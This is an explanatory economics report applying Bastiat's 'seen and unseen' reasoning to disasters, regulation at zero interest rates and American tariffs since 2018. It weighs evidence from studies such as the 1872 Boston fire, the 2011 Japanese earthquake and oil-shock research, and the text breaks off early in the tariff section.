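# The seen and the unseen: Bastiat's reasoning applied to trade and technology policy

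## What Bastiat argued and what the argument assumes

Frédéric Bastiat (1801–1850) was a French economist and politician who argued that people misjudge economic policies because they count only the effects that are easy to notice. He made the case most fully in his July 1850 pamphlet, *What is Seen and What is Not Seen*. A law or habit, he wrote, has a series of effects. The first appears together with its cause, and everyone sees it. The others go unnoticed, but a good economist takes them into account too. The pamphlet's first example is a broken window, and economists still call the mistake it illustrates the broken-window fallacy.

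Bastiat began to publish only in 1844, spurred by Richard Cobden's campaign against the British grain tariffs, according to Econlib's *Annotated Bibliography of Frédéric Bastiat*. He won a seat in the National Assembly after the revolution of February 1848 and died of tuberculosis in 1850, according to La Vie des idées (2010), a French online review. The pamphlet was his last. He lost the first manuscript in a house move and burned the second because he found it too serious. The third version has twelve short chapters, which apply the same reasoning to soldiers, taxes, theatres, public works, tariffs, machines and other matters.

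In this report, a seen effect is a consequence that comes quickly and is easy to trace to its cause. An unseen effect is one that is easy to miss because it comes later, is spread thinly across many people, or is something that never happened.

### The window as a ledger

In Bastiat's example, the son of Jacques Bonhomme, a French name for the ordinary man, breaks a window that will cost six francs to repair. About thirty onlookers console the father by saying that such accidents keep industry going and that glaziers would have no work if nobody broke windows. Bastiat agrees that the repair brings the glazier six francs. But the father can spend those six francs only once, and if the window hadn't broken, he would have spent them on something else, such as replacing his worn-out shoes or buying a book. Bastiat therefore compares the outcomes with and without the accident, both for industry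 as a whole and for Bonhomme.

| | Window broken | Window intact |
|---|---|---|
| Glazier receives | 6 francs | nothing |
| Shoemaker receives | nothing | 6 francs |
| Trade as a whole receives | 6 francs | 6 francs |
| Bonhomme ends with | a window | a window and new shoes |

Trade as a whole takes in the same amount whether or not the window breaks, so the onlookers are wrong to think that the accident encourages industry. Bonhomme is worse off by a pair of shoes. Because he belongs to society and nobody else has gained what he lost, society is poorer by the value of the pane.

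The onlookers' theory had serious defenders. Bastiat mocks the protectionist deputy Saint-Chamans for calculating what industry would gain from the burning of Paris, but he misremembered the example. The pamphlet's modern editor notes that Saint-Chamans had written about the Great Fire of London of 1666 and had put the nation's net gain at about a million pounds. The editor also traces Bastiat's method of counting gains and losses to Perronet Thompson, an English opponent of the grain tariffs. Thompson held that other people lose the amount of a protected producer's gain twice, once as traders who lose business and once as consumers who pay more. In 1847 Bastiat asked the physicist François Arago to help him make this kind of reasoning mathematically rigorous.

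The story has three characters: Bonhomme, the consumer; the glazier, the producer who gains from the accident; and the shoemaker, the producer who loses by it. Bastiat calls the shoemaker essential to the problem and says that he always stays in the shadow. The glazier knows that the broken window brought him work, but the shoemaker has no cancelled order to alert him to his loss, because nobody placed one. Bastiat cannot be sure that the loser is a shoemaker ("or any other producer"), and the loss could equally fall on a bookseller, or on six tradesmen at a franc each.

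An essay from the American Institute for Economic Research generally sides with Bastiat but objects to his use of the word "seen". The onlookers who console the father see only a broken window. They correctly infer that the glazier will gain, but they infer nothing further. Supporters of a tariff likewise work out in advance that buyers will turn to domestic goods, and stop there. The puzzle is then why people readily infer some invisible consequences and miss others. The essay suggests that people lose interest in public questions after the first step, but admits that it has no clear explanation. The correction is fair, and it is the reason for defining a seen effect by how easily people can trace it rather than by whether it is visible.

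Louis Carabini, another sympathiser, thinks Bastiat's accounting is incomplete. In *Bastiat Does Not Go Far Enough* (Mises Daily, 2007), he asks what the glazier would have done that day if the boy had missed. Read literally, Bastiat's account leaves the shoemaker without work when the window breaks and the glazier without work when it does not. Carabini replies that the glazier would have earned his six francs anyway by putting a window into a new house. In a town with little demand for glass, he might fish for a living between repairs, and the hidden loss from a broken window would then be the fish he would have caught. The real loss is the glazier's time, which goes into restoring something the town already had.

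Carabini overstates the disagreement when he says that Bastiat leaves the town with neither gain nor loss. Bastiat's second account, the one for Bonhomme, ends in a loss. But tracing the labour is better than tracing the money, because money only changes hands, whereas a day's work spent on the pane cannot be spent on anything else.

### Effects that come late and things that never happen

Bastiat uses "not seen" in two senses. In his introduction it means effects that come later, as with idleness and extravagance, which are pleasant at first and bitter afterwards. In the window story it means the shoes that are never made. These shoes are a forgone alternative, which is what the same money, labour or time would otherwise have produced. The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best forgone alternative. When Bonhomme spends six francs on glass, the opportunity cost is what the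 shoes would have been worth to him.

The distinction between late effects and forgone alternatives matters because people discover them in different ways. Bastiat says people learn from experience, which is effective but brutal, or from foresight, which is gentler. Experience teaches people that fire burns by burning them, so he would like foresight to replace it as far as possible. This contrast works well for late effects. If a government prints money to pay its bills, prices will eventually rise, and voters will feel it whether or not anyone warned them. But however long people wait, they will never see the shoes that went unbought because of the broken window. The shoemaker may notice that trade is slow, but nothing in his shop connects that to a boy breaking a window. Bastiat's claim that experience teaches all the effects of an act by making people feel them is therefore wrong for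 forgone alternatives.

A forgone alternative exists only in the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the policy or event. Measuring it means comparing what did happen with something that left no records. A researcher can ask the owner of one household what he would have done, though he may be mistaken. Nobody can answer that question for a tariff or a safety rule, so the researcher must estimate the counterfactual from something observable, such as a similar region that the policy did not affect or the trend before the policy began.

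Late effects have to be compared with what would have happened otherwise, since prices might have risen anyway. Carabini's question about the glazier shows that the effects everybody sees need the same comparison. But a late effect can at least be observed, even if its cause is in doubt, whereas the size of a forgone alternative, and even what it is, depends on the comparison. This makes forgone alternatives easy to overlook and easy to exaggerate.

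Bastiat also claims that it "almost always happens" that a favourable first effect leads to disastrous later ones, and the reverse. This is an empirical claim, and it does not follow from his method of counting unseen effects along with visible ones, because the unseen effects may cancel the visible effect, outweigh it or add to it.

### What Bastiat grants

Bastiat accepts that public spending can be worthwhile. His chapter on demobilisation imagines a proposal to discharge a hundred thousand soldiers and save taxpayers a hundred million francs. If the country needs the men for its security, he has "nothing to say" against paying them, because taxpayers get security for their money. He objects when a speaker counts the cost as a second benefit by arguing that soldiers eat, drink and wear uniforms, and so give business to garrison towns.

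To show the error, Bastiat reduces the case to one man and a thousand francs. Recruiters take the man from his village, tax collectors take the money, and both go to the garrison at Metz. The tradesmen of Metz gain what the village tradesmen lose, and the money circulates as before. But three hundred days of drill have replaced three hundred days of digging and ploughing. France gets protection in exchange for the lost farm work, unless the army already has more men than it needs.

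In the chapter on taxes in Econlib's translation of *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen*, Bastiat tells anyone who wants a new government office to "prove its usefulness". He concedes that officials nearly always give the taxpayer a service worth the tax, just as a shoemaker gives him shoes for his money. But he rejects the additional argument that the official's salary supports the official's grocer, because the taxpayer could have spent the same money at his own grocer. He treats theatre subsidies in the same way, listing reasons for and against them without taking a side and attacking only the claim that they create employment.

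Bastiat even accepts public works as relief in a crisis or a severe winter. He writes that they can do some good then, in the way that insurance does. They add nothing to the total of work and wages, but move some from ordinary times to hard times, at a loss.

Bastiat makes some very strong claims alongside these concessions. In the theatre chapter, he writes that public spending is "always a substitute for private spending" and adds nothing to the lot of the working class as a whole. His rule against counting costs as benefits is sound bookkeeping and needs almost no assumptions, but his claim that the totals never change needs several.

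### Four assumptions

The argument first assumes that the owner would have spent the money. Suppose that Bonhomme would have left his six francs in a drawer all year. Then the glazier gains six francs, no shoemaker loses anything, and total sales are higher with the accident than without it. Bastiat would still be right that Bonhomme is six francs poorer, but wrong that industry as a whole gains nothing. He knew that his argument needed this assumption. In the chapter on machines, where an employer saves a franc by dismissing a worker, he says that the saving gives work to others however it is spent, and adds in brackets, without offering evidence, "and it always is".

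Bastiat also assumes that there are no idle resources, the economists' term for workers, machines and savings that would otherwise go unused. If the glazier had no new house to work on and no fish to catch, his afternoon had little value elsewhere, so the repair cost society less than six francs. The usual case for public spending in a slump starts from this point. The speaker in the demobilisation chapter objects that there is unemployment everywhere. Bastiat answers that discharging the soldiers also returns to taxpayers the money that will hire them. That may settle how much money is available for wages, but not how long a discharged soldier looks for work. When the same question comes up over machines, Bastiat says, in Econlib's translation, that the workers and the money get together "eventually".

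The ledger also uses prices to measure what things are worth to society. Six francs of glass and six francs of shoes cancel out because buyers would pay six francs for either. But suppose the tannery that supplies the shoemaker pollutes a river. The price of shoes leaves out the harm to people who live along it. This harm is an externality, an effect, good or bad, on people who took no part in the decision. Where externalities are large, a forgone alternative may be worth much more or much less to society than its price, so the ledger can balance in francs while society gains or loses.

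The last assumption is that gains and losses may be added across people. Saying that the glazier's gain of six francs cancels the shoemaker's loss treats a franc as equally important to both. If the glazier is hungry and the shoemaker is rich, many people would say that the two do not cancel. Bastiat comes close to stating this assumption when he discusses a subsidy of sixty thousand francs to the Paris theatres. He says that it lowers the wages of ploughmen and blacksmiths and raises those of singers and hairdressers by the same amount, and that nothing proves the second class is more important than the first. Giving both classes equal weight is a reasonable default, but it is a moral judgement that does not follow from the arithmetic.

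Analysts must also decide how far to trace a policy's effects. Partial equilibrium analysis studies one market and holds the rest of the economy fixed. For a steel tariff, it would estimate the pass-through (the share of the tax that shows up in the price buyers pay) and the change in the amount of steel sold. General equilibrium analysis lets all markets adjust together. It would trace the effects of the higher steel price on downstream industries, which use steel as an input, such as carmaking, and then on wages, exchange rates and the demand for everything else. The onlookers in Bastiat's story consider only the glass trade. His third person, the shoemaker, is a first step towards general equilibrium analysis, but the story ends before the shoemaker cuts his own spending. Tracing the effects further captures more of the hidden ones but requires more assumptions about how markets respond.

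### Hazlitt's one lesson and Quiggin's two

After the Second World War, Bastiat's works found new readers in the United States, where, according to La Vie des idées, admirers reprinted them as libertarian manifestos against "collectivism". The journalist Henry Hazlitt did the most to spread the argument. He described *Economics in One Lesson* (1946) as a modernisation, extension and generalisation of Bastiat's 1850 pamphlet. In his version of the broken window, a baker pays fifty dollars for the repair, and the unseen person is a tailor who would otherwise have sold him a suit. The lesson of the title is to consider a policy's longer-term effects as well as its immediate ones, and to trace them "not merely for one group but for all groups".

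Like Bastiat, Hazlitt accepts that a bridge is justified if it solves a real traffic problem and people need it more than the things taxpayers would otherwise have bought. He objects to a bridge built to create five hundred jobs, which he says only diverts work. He is more definite than Bastiat about the numbers, writing that for every public job on a million-dollar bridge, the tax destroys a private job somewhere else. He also describes an opposite error, made by economists who looked only at long-run results for the whole community and grew callous towards the people a change hurt immediately. He thought few of his contemporaries made this error.

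Bastiat also offers an explanation for why some effects get much more attention than others. He argues that each producer wants everything to be plentiful except what he sells. Groups that stand to gain from a policy will hire the best advocates they can find. Unlike the glaziers, people who lose a sale they never knew about cannot form an association.

The Australian economist John Quiggin replied with *Economics in Two Lessons* (2019), which organises the dispute around opportunity cost. His short article for his university, also titled *Economics in two lessons*, defines the opportunity cost of something as "what you must give up so that you can have it". Hazlitt had written that everything "is produced at the expense of forgoing something else", but never used the term "opportunity cost". In *Some Reviews of Quiggin's Economics in Two Lessons*, Vienneau (2019) thinks that by supplying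 the term, Quiggin makes Hazlitt more coherent than he was.

Lesson One, which Quiggin accepts, is that market prices "reflect and determine opportunity costs faced by consumers and producers". Lesson Two is that prices "don't reflect all the opportunity costs we face as a society". In a *Draft Preface* (2015), Quiggin argues that the difference matters because Hazlitt can move from "every policy has a hidden cost" to "the hidden cost is larger than the benefit" only by taking market prices as the true measure of cost. If they are, any departure from the market outcome gives up more than it gains.

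Quiggin then makes three objections to that premise. In a depression, wages do not measure what an unemployed worker's time is worth elsewhere. Monopoly, pollution and other market failures make prices differ from social costs. And market prices depend on who owned what at the start, so they are not evidence that the starting distribution was right. According to Econlib's *Does Economics Need More than One Lesson?*, he also draws on a principle he credits to the economist Friedrich Wieser, that an extra dollar means less to a person who already has many. These objections bear on all four of Bastiat's assumptions except the one that the baker would have spent his fifty dollars.

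The sharpest replies came from the Austrian school, the followers of Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, who see a market as a continuing process of discovery and distrust models that assume equilibrium. David Gordon complained in a review that Quiggin had interpreted Hazlitt using a theory Hazlitt did not hold, in which prices match opportunity costs because the economy is already in equilibrium. In *Was Hazlitt an Austrian economist?*, Quiggin quotes the complaint and answers that the two schools agree on the topics in Hazlitt's book, since both rely on prices to reflect opportunity costs.

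Hazlitt's 1946 text partly supports each side. He writes that "in an economy in equilibrium" one industry can expand only at the expense of others. But he also describes prices as signals that keep correcting mistakes, which, as Vienneau observes, requires only that the economy move towards equilibrium, not that it be there.

Peter Boettke makes a more substantial objection in Reason's *The Third Lesson of Economics*. He says that Hazlitt knew markets are imperfect, but governments are imperfect too, so the useful comparison is between two imperfect institutions. Van Den Hauwe (2022), in *Review of Economics in Two Lessons*, says that Quiggin comes close to the "nirvana fallacy" by measuring real markets against an ideal and then assuming that a real government will close the gap. This is a good argument against moving straight from a market failure to a policy, but it does not justify the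 step that Quiggin criticised. If prices omit some costs, a hidden cost no longer proves that a policy does more harm than good, and somebody has to estimate both the harm and the good.

David Henderson, reviewing Quiggin's book for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, conceded more to Quiggin than the Austrians did. He called the point about unemployment a good one, though easy to overstate, because glaziers may be busy even when other trades are not. He rejected Quiggin's claim that the window story requires everyone to face the same prices. He agreed that it is hard to conceive of a plausible free-market solution to air or ocean pollution. His main complaint was that Quiggin spends only one page on government failures, and he wanted a third lesson on why governments do so badly even where markets also do badly.

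## Fires, earthquakes and storms: can destruction pay?

The Vicomte de Saint-Chamans, whom Bastiat mocked for calculating what industry would gain if Paris burned, was answering the economist Joseph Droz. According to the notes in the Online Library of Liberty's text of the pamphlet, Droz had warned that suddenly losing much of Europe's capital would cause severe hardship and take a long time to overcome. Saint-Chamans replied that people had quickly replaced what they lost in the Great Fire of London. The fire destroyed 13,200 houses and left 70,000 to 80,000 people homeless. The housing alone was worth about £3.2 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Facing up to catastrophe*. For the nation to gain a net £1 million, as Saint-Chamans claimed it did, the rebuilding would have had to bring more than £4 million in benefits that the nation would not otherwise have had.

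Saint-Chamans confused how fast a city recovers with whether it ends up richer. We can measure the recovery by a year's output or employment, but to judge whether the city is richer we also need to compare what people owned before and after the disaster. National income statistics include the building of a new house but do not subtract the old house that burned, so a city can have record output and still be poorer. Most modern studies of disasters measure income or output, and a rise in either must be weighed against what was destroyed.

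### Six francs in a drawer

If Jacques Bonhomme would otherwise have left his six francs in a drawer, the broken window raises total sales, although he is still six francs poorer. If the glazier also has no other work, employment rises by an afternoon's work. And if the glazier then buys shoes from a shoemaker who is also short of work, the town gets a pair of shoes that nobody would otherwise have made.

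When resources are idle, then, the onlookers are right that the broken window helps trade, and they could be right that it helps the town as a whole. But any benefit comes from Bonhomme spending money that would otherwise have stayed in the drawer. He could have paid the same glazier to put a window into a dark back room. The glazier and the shoemaker would have had just as much work, and the house would have had an extra window. Destruction is a poor stimulus even where stimulus works, and there is a case for it only if nothing more useful would get the money spent.

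Bastiat assumed that someone would spend whatever was saved. Normally a saver puts the six francs in a bank, and if few people want to borrow, interest rates fall until more do. Eggertsson and Krugman (2011), in *Debt, Deleveraging, and the Liquidity Trap*, modelled a slump in which this adjustment fails. People with large debts suddenly have to cut their spending to pay them off. Interest rates would have to fall a long way to persuade others to spend in their place, but a central bank cannot push them much below zero, because savers can hold cash instead. Economists call this a liquidity trap.

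Paul Krugman, an economist and *New York Times* columnist, challenged Bastiat's argument in September 2011, after President Obama dropped a plan to tighten the limit on ozone pollution. In a text reprinted by Truthout, he wrote that the United States was in a liquidity trap, where "the broken windows fallacy ceases to be a fallacy". He argued that anything that forces firms to replace capital can then raise spending and employment, even if it seems to make the firms poorer. The ozone rule would therefore have created jobs, in his view, because firms would have had to buy new equipment. In a longer extract on the blog Consulting by RPM (2011), he credits John Maynard Keynes, who thought that a slump lasts until enough plant has worn out or become obsolete for firms to start spending again.

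The economist Alex Tabarrok replied in Marginal Revolution's *The breaking windows fallacy* (2011) that Krugman needed even stronger assumptions than the onlookers did. Cafe Hayek's *Breaking windows* (2011) quotes his reason, which is that one random accident is a sunk cost and in basic theory does not change what a firm finds profitable. A regulation is more like a rise in the rate at which windows break. A firm that expects to replace its equipment more often will earn less from each piece and may buy less of it, which would offset some of the forced spending.

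### Interest rates at zero

Krugman's argument depends on firms having to buy things. The standard models that central banks use, which economists call new Keynesian, lead to a similar conclusion without any forced purchases. Wieland (2017), in *Are Negative Supply Shocks Expansionary at the Zero Lower Bound?*, reduced the mechanism to two relationships:

- growth in consumption = *i* − *π* − *ρ*
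- *π* = *κ* × (the discounted sum of future values of *c* − *a*)

Here *i* is the interest rate, *π* is inflation and *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future. Consumption, *c*, and productivity, *a*, are measured as departures from normal, and *κ* sets how strongly costs affect prices. In the first line, people put off spending when the real interest rate, *i* − *π*, is high. In the second, inflation rises when people expect production to cost more.

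An earthquake that destroys factories works like a fall in *a*. Production costs more, so people expect higher inflation. In normal times the central bank raises *i* by more than the rise in inflation, so the real interest rate goes up, people postpone purchases and output falls. If *i* is stuck at zero, the higher inflation lowers the real interest rate instead. By the first relationship, consumption must then decline over time. Since it ends up back at normal, it must start above normal, so people spend more straight away and output rises. In a larger model of the same type, Wieland held interest rates constant for 25 years, to match Japan's long spell near zero, and destroyed 1% of the capital stock. Output rose by almost 2%.

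In these models, wasteful government spending raises output the same way destruction does, so evidence about destruction is also evidence about how much a government can achieve by spending in a slump.

Japan provided a test on 11 March 2011, when a magnitude-9.0 earthquake set off a tsunami. Short-term interest rates were already close to zero. Professional forecasters raised their inflation forecasts for 2011 by 0.3 percentage points, and long-term interest rates fell slightly, so the model's conditions held. But output fell by 2.0% between the last quarter of 2010 and the first quarter of 2011, and consumption fell by 1.8%. Wieland also compared Japan's growth with forecasts from before the disaster. In February 2011 forecasters expected the economy to grow by 1.5% that year, but it shrank by 0.4%.

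This is strong evidence that the earthquake reduced output, though it is only one event. The disaster also caused an electricity shortage and broke supply chains. In the model, firms that lose machines can meet extra demand by using more labour, but a factory without power cannot. So the mechanism may exist but be too weak to matter after a real catastrophe.

### Why two studies of oil prices disagree

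Sudden cuts in the world's oil supply also raise production costs, and they happen often enough for researchers to compare many cases. Wieland studied Japan's response to such cuts between 1986 and 2015, separating the years when interest rates were near zero from the rest. In the near-zero years, industrial production fell and unemployment rose after a cut, even though expected inflation went up and interest rates did not. The estimated damage was worse than in normal times, but the difference was within the margin of error.

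*How Oil Shocks Propagate* (Miyamoto, Nguyen and Sergeyev, 2026) found the opposite using data from 1975 to 2019. When interest rates were near zero, a rise in the oil price was followed by higher industrial production and lower unemployment in Japan. At normal rates, production fell. The pattern was the same in the United States, where production was up by nearly 0.8% after 16 months when rates were near zero and down by as much as 0.9% otherwise. British results were similar.

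| | Wieland's oil shocks | OPEC-announcement shocks |
|---|---|---|
| How the study identifies a shock | Unexpected change in world oil production | Oil futures prices on days when OPEC, the oil producers' group, announces output plans |
| Size of the shock | Raises the oil price by just over 1% after six months | Raises the oil price by 10% at once |
| Japanese industrial production, rates near zero | Down 0.6% after two months | Up about 1% after a year |
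| Japanese industrial production, normal rates | No clear fall | Down over 1% after a year |

The two studies disagree mainly because they identify oil shocks differently. Wieland followed an earlier study by Lutz Kilian and counted any change in oil production that past data cannot predict as a shock. These shocks hardly move the oil price. When Miyamoto and colleagues used Kilian's shocks in their own analysis, they too found no significant difference between the results at zero and at normal interest rates. They then tried a third set of shocks, which does move the oil price, and got results similar to their original ones.

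The newer study is the better test, because we can learn little about the effects of expensive oil from a shock that barely changes its price. But no such contrast appeared in Canada or the euro area, which also had periods of almost constant interest rates. The study's quarterly estimates for Japanese GDP point the same way as the monthly ones but are much less precise. Actual inflation, unlike expected inflation, rose more in normal periods than at zero rates, which does not fit the theory neatly.

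Higher production also does not mean that Japan gained. Japan imported oil throughout the period, so it paid foreigners more for each barrel even as its factories were busier. The study supports Krugman's claim about spending and jobs better than Wieland's did, but it did not measure whether anyone was better off. It also does not change the fact that output fell after the earthquake.

### Does regulation cost less in a slump?

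The ozone decision that provoked Krugman also prompted a study of regulation, *The Countercyclical Benefits of Regulatory Costs* (Mechanick and Weber, 2024). The Environmental Protection Agency had estimated that a tighter ozone limit would prevent roughly 1,500 to 4,300 deaths a year, and its median estimate of the annual net benefit was $1.4 billion. Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, rejected the rule and wrote of the need to keep burdens down "in this economically challenging time". The legal scholars Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner later developed this reasoning, arguing that a regulation resembles a tax, so a government should relax it in a recession, just as it might cut taxes.

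Mechanick and Weber accept the comparison with a tax but reject the conclusion when interest rates are at zero. In their example, a rule makes factories run a pollution scrubber more often, which raises their costs and prices. Higher inflation lowers the real interest rate, so borrowing becomes cheaper and firms invest more. The extra investment makes up for some of the output lost to the rule, and in the standard models it more than makes up for the loss.

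The claim that a rule reduces output less when interest rates are zero is easier to support than the claim that it raises output. The first claim requires only that the rule raises inflation and that inflation does some good in a slump. Mechanick and Weber cite a study of 31 countries by Adil Mohommad, which found that stricter environmental policy was associated with higher employment when an economy was far below capacity. The effect shrank and then turned negative as the economy recovered. They also note that American share prices in every industrial sector began to move in the same direction as oil prices once interest rates reached zero after 2008. They concede that lower real interest rates could have raised share prices without any rise in firms' earnings.

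It is less clear that this helps the ozone rule. Wieland reports that Gauti Eggertsson, Krugman's co-author, rejected some earlier tests of these models because the cost increases in them were permanent or predictable. Eggertsson's objection was that such increases would not have raised expected inflation and lowered real interest rates, as the mechanism requires. An ozone limit is meant to be permanent, and firms know about it in advance. If Eggertsson is right, the case for the rule as a stimulus rests mostly on the equipment firms would have had to buy, which is Krugman's original point and the one Tabarrok attacked. The rule's health benefits do not depend on whether it stimulates the economy.

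The argument also applies only to slumps severe enough to bring interest rates to zero. At other times, Mechanick and Weber write, a costly rule reduces output directly and leads the central bank to raise interest rates. Slumps that severe are not rare, however. The Federal Reserve's main interest rate was at zero for 60% of the fifteen years before they wrote.

### The Boston fire of 1872

Destruction might also bring a net gain to a city with no idle resources, if something had been stopping owners from replacing bad buildings. Richard Hornbeck and Daniel Keniston examined this possibility by studying the fire that burned much of downtown Boston in November 1872 and killed 13 people.

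Boston was growing fast and had hardly any building rules. Many of its buildings dated from when the city was smaller and poorer, and their owners had little reason to replace them. An owner who put up something better paid the whole cost but shared the benefit with his neighbours, because a good building makes the street more attractive. This benefit to neighbours is an externality and an example of Quiggin's second lesson, since the rent an owner could charge did not reflect the building's full value to the city.

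Suppose five owners each have an old building. Replacing one costs $10,000 and raises the value of the owner's plot by $8,000 and of each of the other four plots by $1,000. The total gain is $12,000, but an owner who rebuilds alone loses $2,000. If all five rebuild, each plot gains $12,000 in value, which leaves each owner $2,000 better off. But an owner who keeps his old building while the other four rebuild gains $4,000, so nobody starts. A fire that burns all five buildings removes the option of keeping an old one. After the 1872 fire in Boston, owners also expected their neighbours to rebuild well, which made a better building more profitable for each of them. Keniston described this as "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy" in the American Economic Association's *How the Great Fire of 1872 helped Boston grow* (2017).

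To test the idea, Hornbeck and Keniston (2016), in *Creative Destruction*, collected tax assessments for individual plots, 6,566 of them in 1872 alone, and followed them until 1894. The assessors valued land and buildings separately. Land value reflects what people will pay for the future use of a site, so it comes closer to measuring wealth than a year's income does. The economists checked the assessments against 88 recorded sales and found a close match. They also found that assessors valued vacant land much like the land under nearby buildings, so a plot did not look more valuable merely because it was empty.

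Between the assessments of 1872 and 1873, land values in the burned area rose by about 18% relative to those in the unburned area. Unburned plots close to the fire gained as well. Hornbeck and Keniston estimated how the gain faded with distance and calculated a total gain across all plots of about $13 million, slightly more than the $12 million value of the buildings that burned. By 1882, buildings in the burned area were worth 67% more than they would have been without the fire.

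The best evidence for the explanation comes from ordinary fires. When a single building burned before 1872, its land did not gain value, although the owner presumably rebuilt. Land values rose only when a whole district had to rebuild at once. If a cleared site or a modern building were enough to raise land values, the single-building fires would have raised them too.

The comparison of $13 million with $12 million is much less secure. When Hornbeck and Keniston let the gain fade along a curve instead of a straight line, they got $16 million, with a standard error of $3.8 million, so a surplus of $1 million is well within the uncertainty. Another formula, which lets the effect extend indefinitely, gave $124 million, but they consider it unreliable because it depends on distances far beyond their data. They also caution that some of the gain may have come from businesses moving in from elsewhere,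 and that they cannot measure every effect on the city as a whole. The $12 million covers only buildings, leaving out deaths and the destroyed contents of the buildings. The land gains were probably about as large as the building losses, but these estimates cannot establish that the fire made Boston richer overall.

The drawer story also applies here in a different form. The gain came from rebuilding together, and the city could in principle have had it without a fire, by clearing the district in an orderly way or regulating what owners built. That would not have been easy, since even after the fire, attempts to bring all the bootmakers into one street mostly failed, and landowners resisted most of the city's efforts to take land for wider streets.

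### Storms, and who pays for recovery

Boston's problem may be unusual. Researchers who study many disasters find both losses and gains, depending partly on whether they look at countries or counties.

Hsiang and Jina (2014), in *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, used weather data to reconstruct every country's exposure to 6,700 tropical cyclones between 1950 and 2008, then compared each country's growth before and after a storm. In both rich and poor countries, national income fell below its earlier trend and had not recovered twenty years later. A storm year worse than 90% of the others lowered income per person by 7.4% after two decades, equal to almost four years of average growth. In Bastiat's terms, this loss is an unseen effect of the first kind, one that comes late. A casual observer would also miss it as it happened, because it built up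 through slightly slower growth over fifteen years.

Roth Tran and Wilson (2025), in *The Local Economic Impact of Natural Disasters*, found a more favourable result for American counties. They studied disasters between 1980 and 2017 that led to a federal disaster declaration, and so to federal aid. Eight years later, income per person in the affected counties was on average about 0.5% higher than it would otherwise have been. Wages and house prices were also higher, while employment and population had not changed. Hurricanes and tornadoes accounted for most of the gain, while floods, severe storms and fires brought little or none.

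Part of the gain may come from a change in who lives in the county. If rebuilt homes cost more, poorer workers may leave and better-paid ones move in, which would raise average income without making any individual richer. Roth Tran and Wilson estimate that such shifts explain some, but probably not all, of the rise in wages. They found no sign that poverty fell.

Several of their results suggest that outside money paid for much of the recovery. Income rose most where the damage was greatest, and aid and insurance payments follow damage closely. Income did not rise with wind speed, which measures the storm itself. They also found no lasting gain after disasters that struck before the Stafford Act of 1988, which expanded federal disaster aid. *The Effect of Natural Disasters on Economic Activity in US Counties* (Boustan, Kahn, Rhode and colleagues, 2017) found that severe disasters drove people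 away and lowered house prices and rents by 2.5% to 5%. Its data run from 1920 to 2010, so they come mostly from before the Stafford Act.

This would help reconcile the findings for American counties with those of the cyclone study. A county can receive money from the rest of the country, but a country has to pay for most of its own rebuilding. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because other international studies have found smaller losses than Hsiang and Jina did, and sometimes gains, in rich countries.

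A county that rebuilds with federal money resembles Metz, the garrison town in Bastiat's chapter on soldiers, where tradesmen gained what village tradesmen lost. Roth Tran and Wilson looked for similar losses by estimating how a disaster affects other counties up to 600 miles away. Counties within 200 miles tended to gain, and those between 200 and 400 miles away tended to lose. After eight years the net effect on the whole region was close to zero, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate gain or loss. In the 2020 version of their paper, they had written that the long-run regional effect might be negative.

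They did not trace the payments, so they cannot say how much of a county's gain came from taxpayers or insurers elsewhere. They also did not try to judge whether the spending was worthwhile, though they raise the possibility that aid has been too generous and encourages people to build where the next storm will hit. The regional estimate also misses some of the people who pay, because federal taxes fall on households across the country, most of them more than 600 miles from any given disaster. If each household loses a few dollars, income falls slightly almost everywhere, and a loss that all counties share does not show up in a comparison between them.

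## American tariffs since 2018: who pays and who loses work

A tariff, like federal disaster aid, takes a little from households everywhere and gives a lot to a few places. Bastiat discusses trade restrictions in a chapter of his 1850 pamphlet, titled "Restraint of Trade" in Econlib's translation. In his example, Belgian iron sells in France for ten francs per hundred kilograms, and a French mine owner wants to charge fifteen. He considers shooting anyone who comes to the border to buy it, decides that this would be dangerous and expensive, and asks parliament for a law instead. Parliament bans Belgian iron. The mine owner raises his price by five francs and hires more men, and his suppliers get more orders, as he promised.

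### One gain and two losses

Jacques Bonhomme has fifteen francs and needs a hundred kilograms of iron. Before the ban on Belgian iron, he spends ten francs on goods from a Parisian milliner, which he or a merchant trades for the iron, and he buys a book with the other five. After the ban, he pays the mine owner all fifteen francs for the iron.

| | Belgian iron allowed | Belgian iron banned |
|---|---|---|
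| Mine owner receives | nothing | 15 francs |
| Milliner receives | 10 francs | nothing |
| Publisher receives | 5 francs | nothing |
| French industry as a whole receives | 15 francs | 15 francs |
| Bonhomme ends with | iron and a book | iron |

Bastiat sums this up as one gain and two losses. The mine owner gains five francs. Bonhomme loses five, because he pays fifteen for what used to cost ten, and French industry loses the five he would have spent elsewhere. The gain offsets only one of these losses, so the other is a "dead loss". This is a numerical example of Perronet Thompson's double loss.

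The sum mixes two cases. The table describes iron that France used to import. If that iron costs the mine owner the full fifteen francs to produce, he makes no profit, and France uses fifteen francs' worth of labour to get what ten francs' worth of millinery used to buy. France is then poorer by a book, as Bastiat says. But the five-franc gain comes from iron that the mine owner was already selling at ten francs, on which he now earns five francs more for the same work. Bastiat's second loss disappears in this case, because the mine owner can afford the book that Bonhomme no longer can, so the publisher need not lose a sale and France still has both the iron and the book.

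Most cases lie in between. If the new French iron costs twelve francs to make, the mine owner keeps three of Bonhomme's extra five francs and nobody gets the other two, which economists call a deadweight loss. Bastiat is right that the ban makes France poorer, but the loss is usually smaller than his figure of five francs.

Bastiat also leaves out of his ledger several things that matter for a modern tariff. A ban raises no money, but if parliament instead taxed Belgian iron at five francs and Bonhomme kept buying it, the treasury would collect the five francs. Bastiat mentions twenty thousand customs officers who cost taxpayers twenty-five million francs, but he doesn't include them in the sum. The Belgians might cut their price to eight francs to keep their customers, in which case Bonhomme would pay thirteen and Belgium would bear two francs of the tax. Or Belgium might retaliate by taxing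 French millinery. Bastiat also treats the French cost of iron as fixed, although supporters of protection argue that a sheltered industry can learn to produce more cheaply.

### How a steel tariff reaches people who use steel

In February 2018 the Trump administration put tariffs on washing machines and solar panels, and in March it added tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. From July it taxed a growing list of Chinese goods. The early tariffs fell mainly on materials and parts, and some reports said the administration chose these to spare consumers. If so, it moved the cost to the American factories that buy them, where voters were less likely to notice it.

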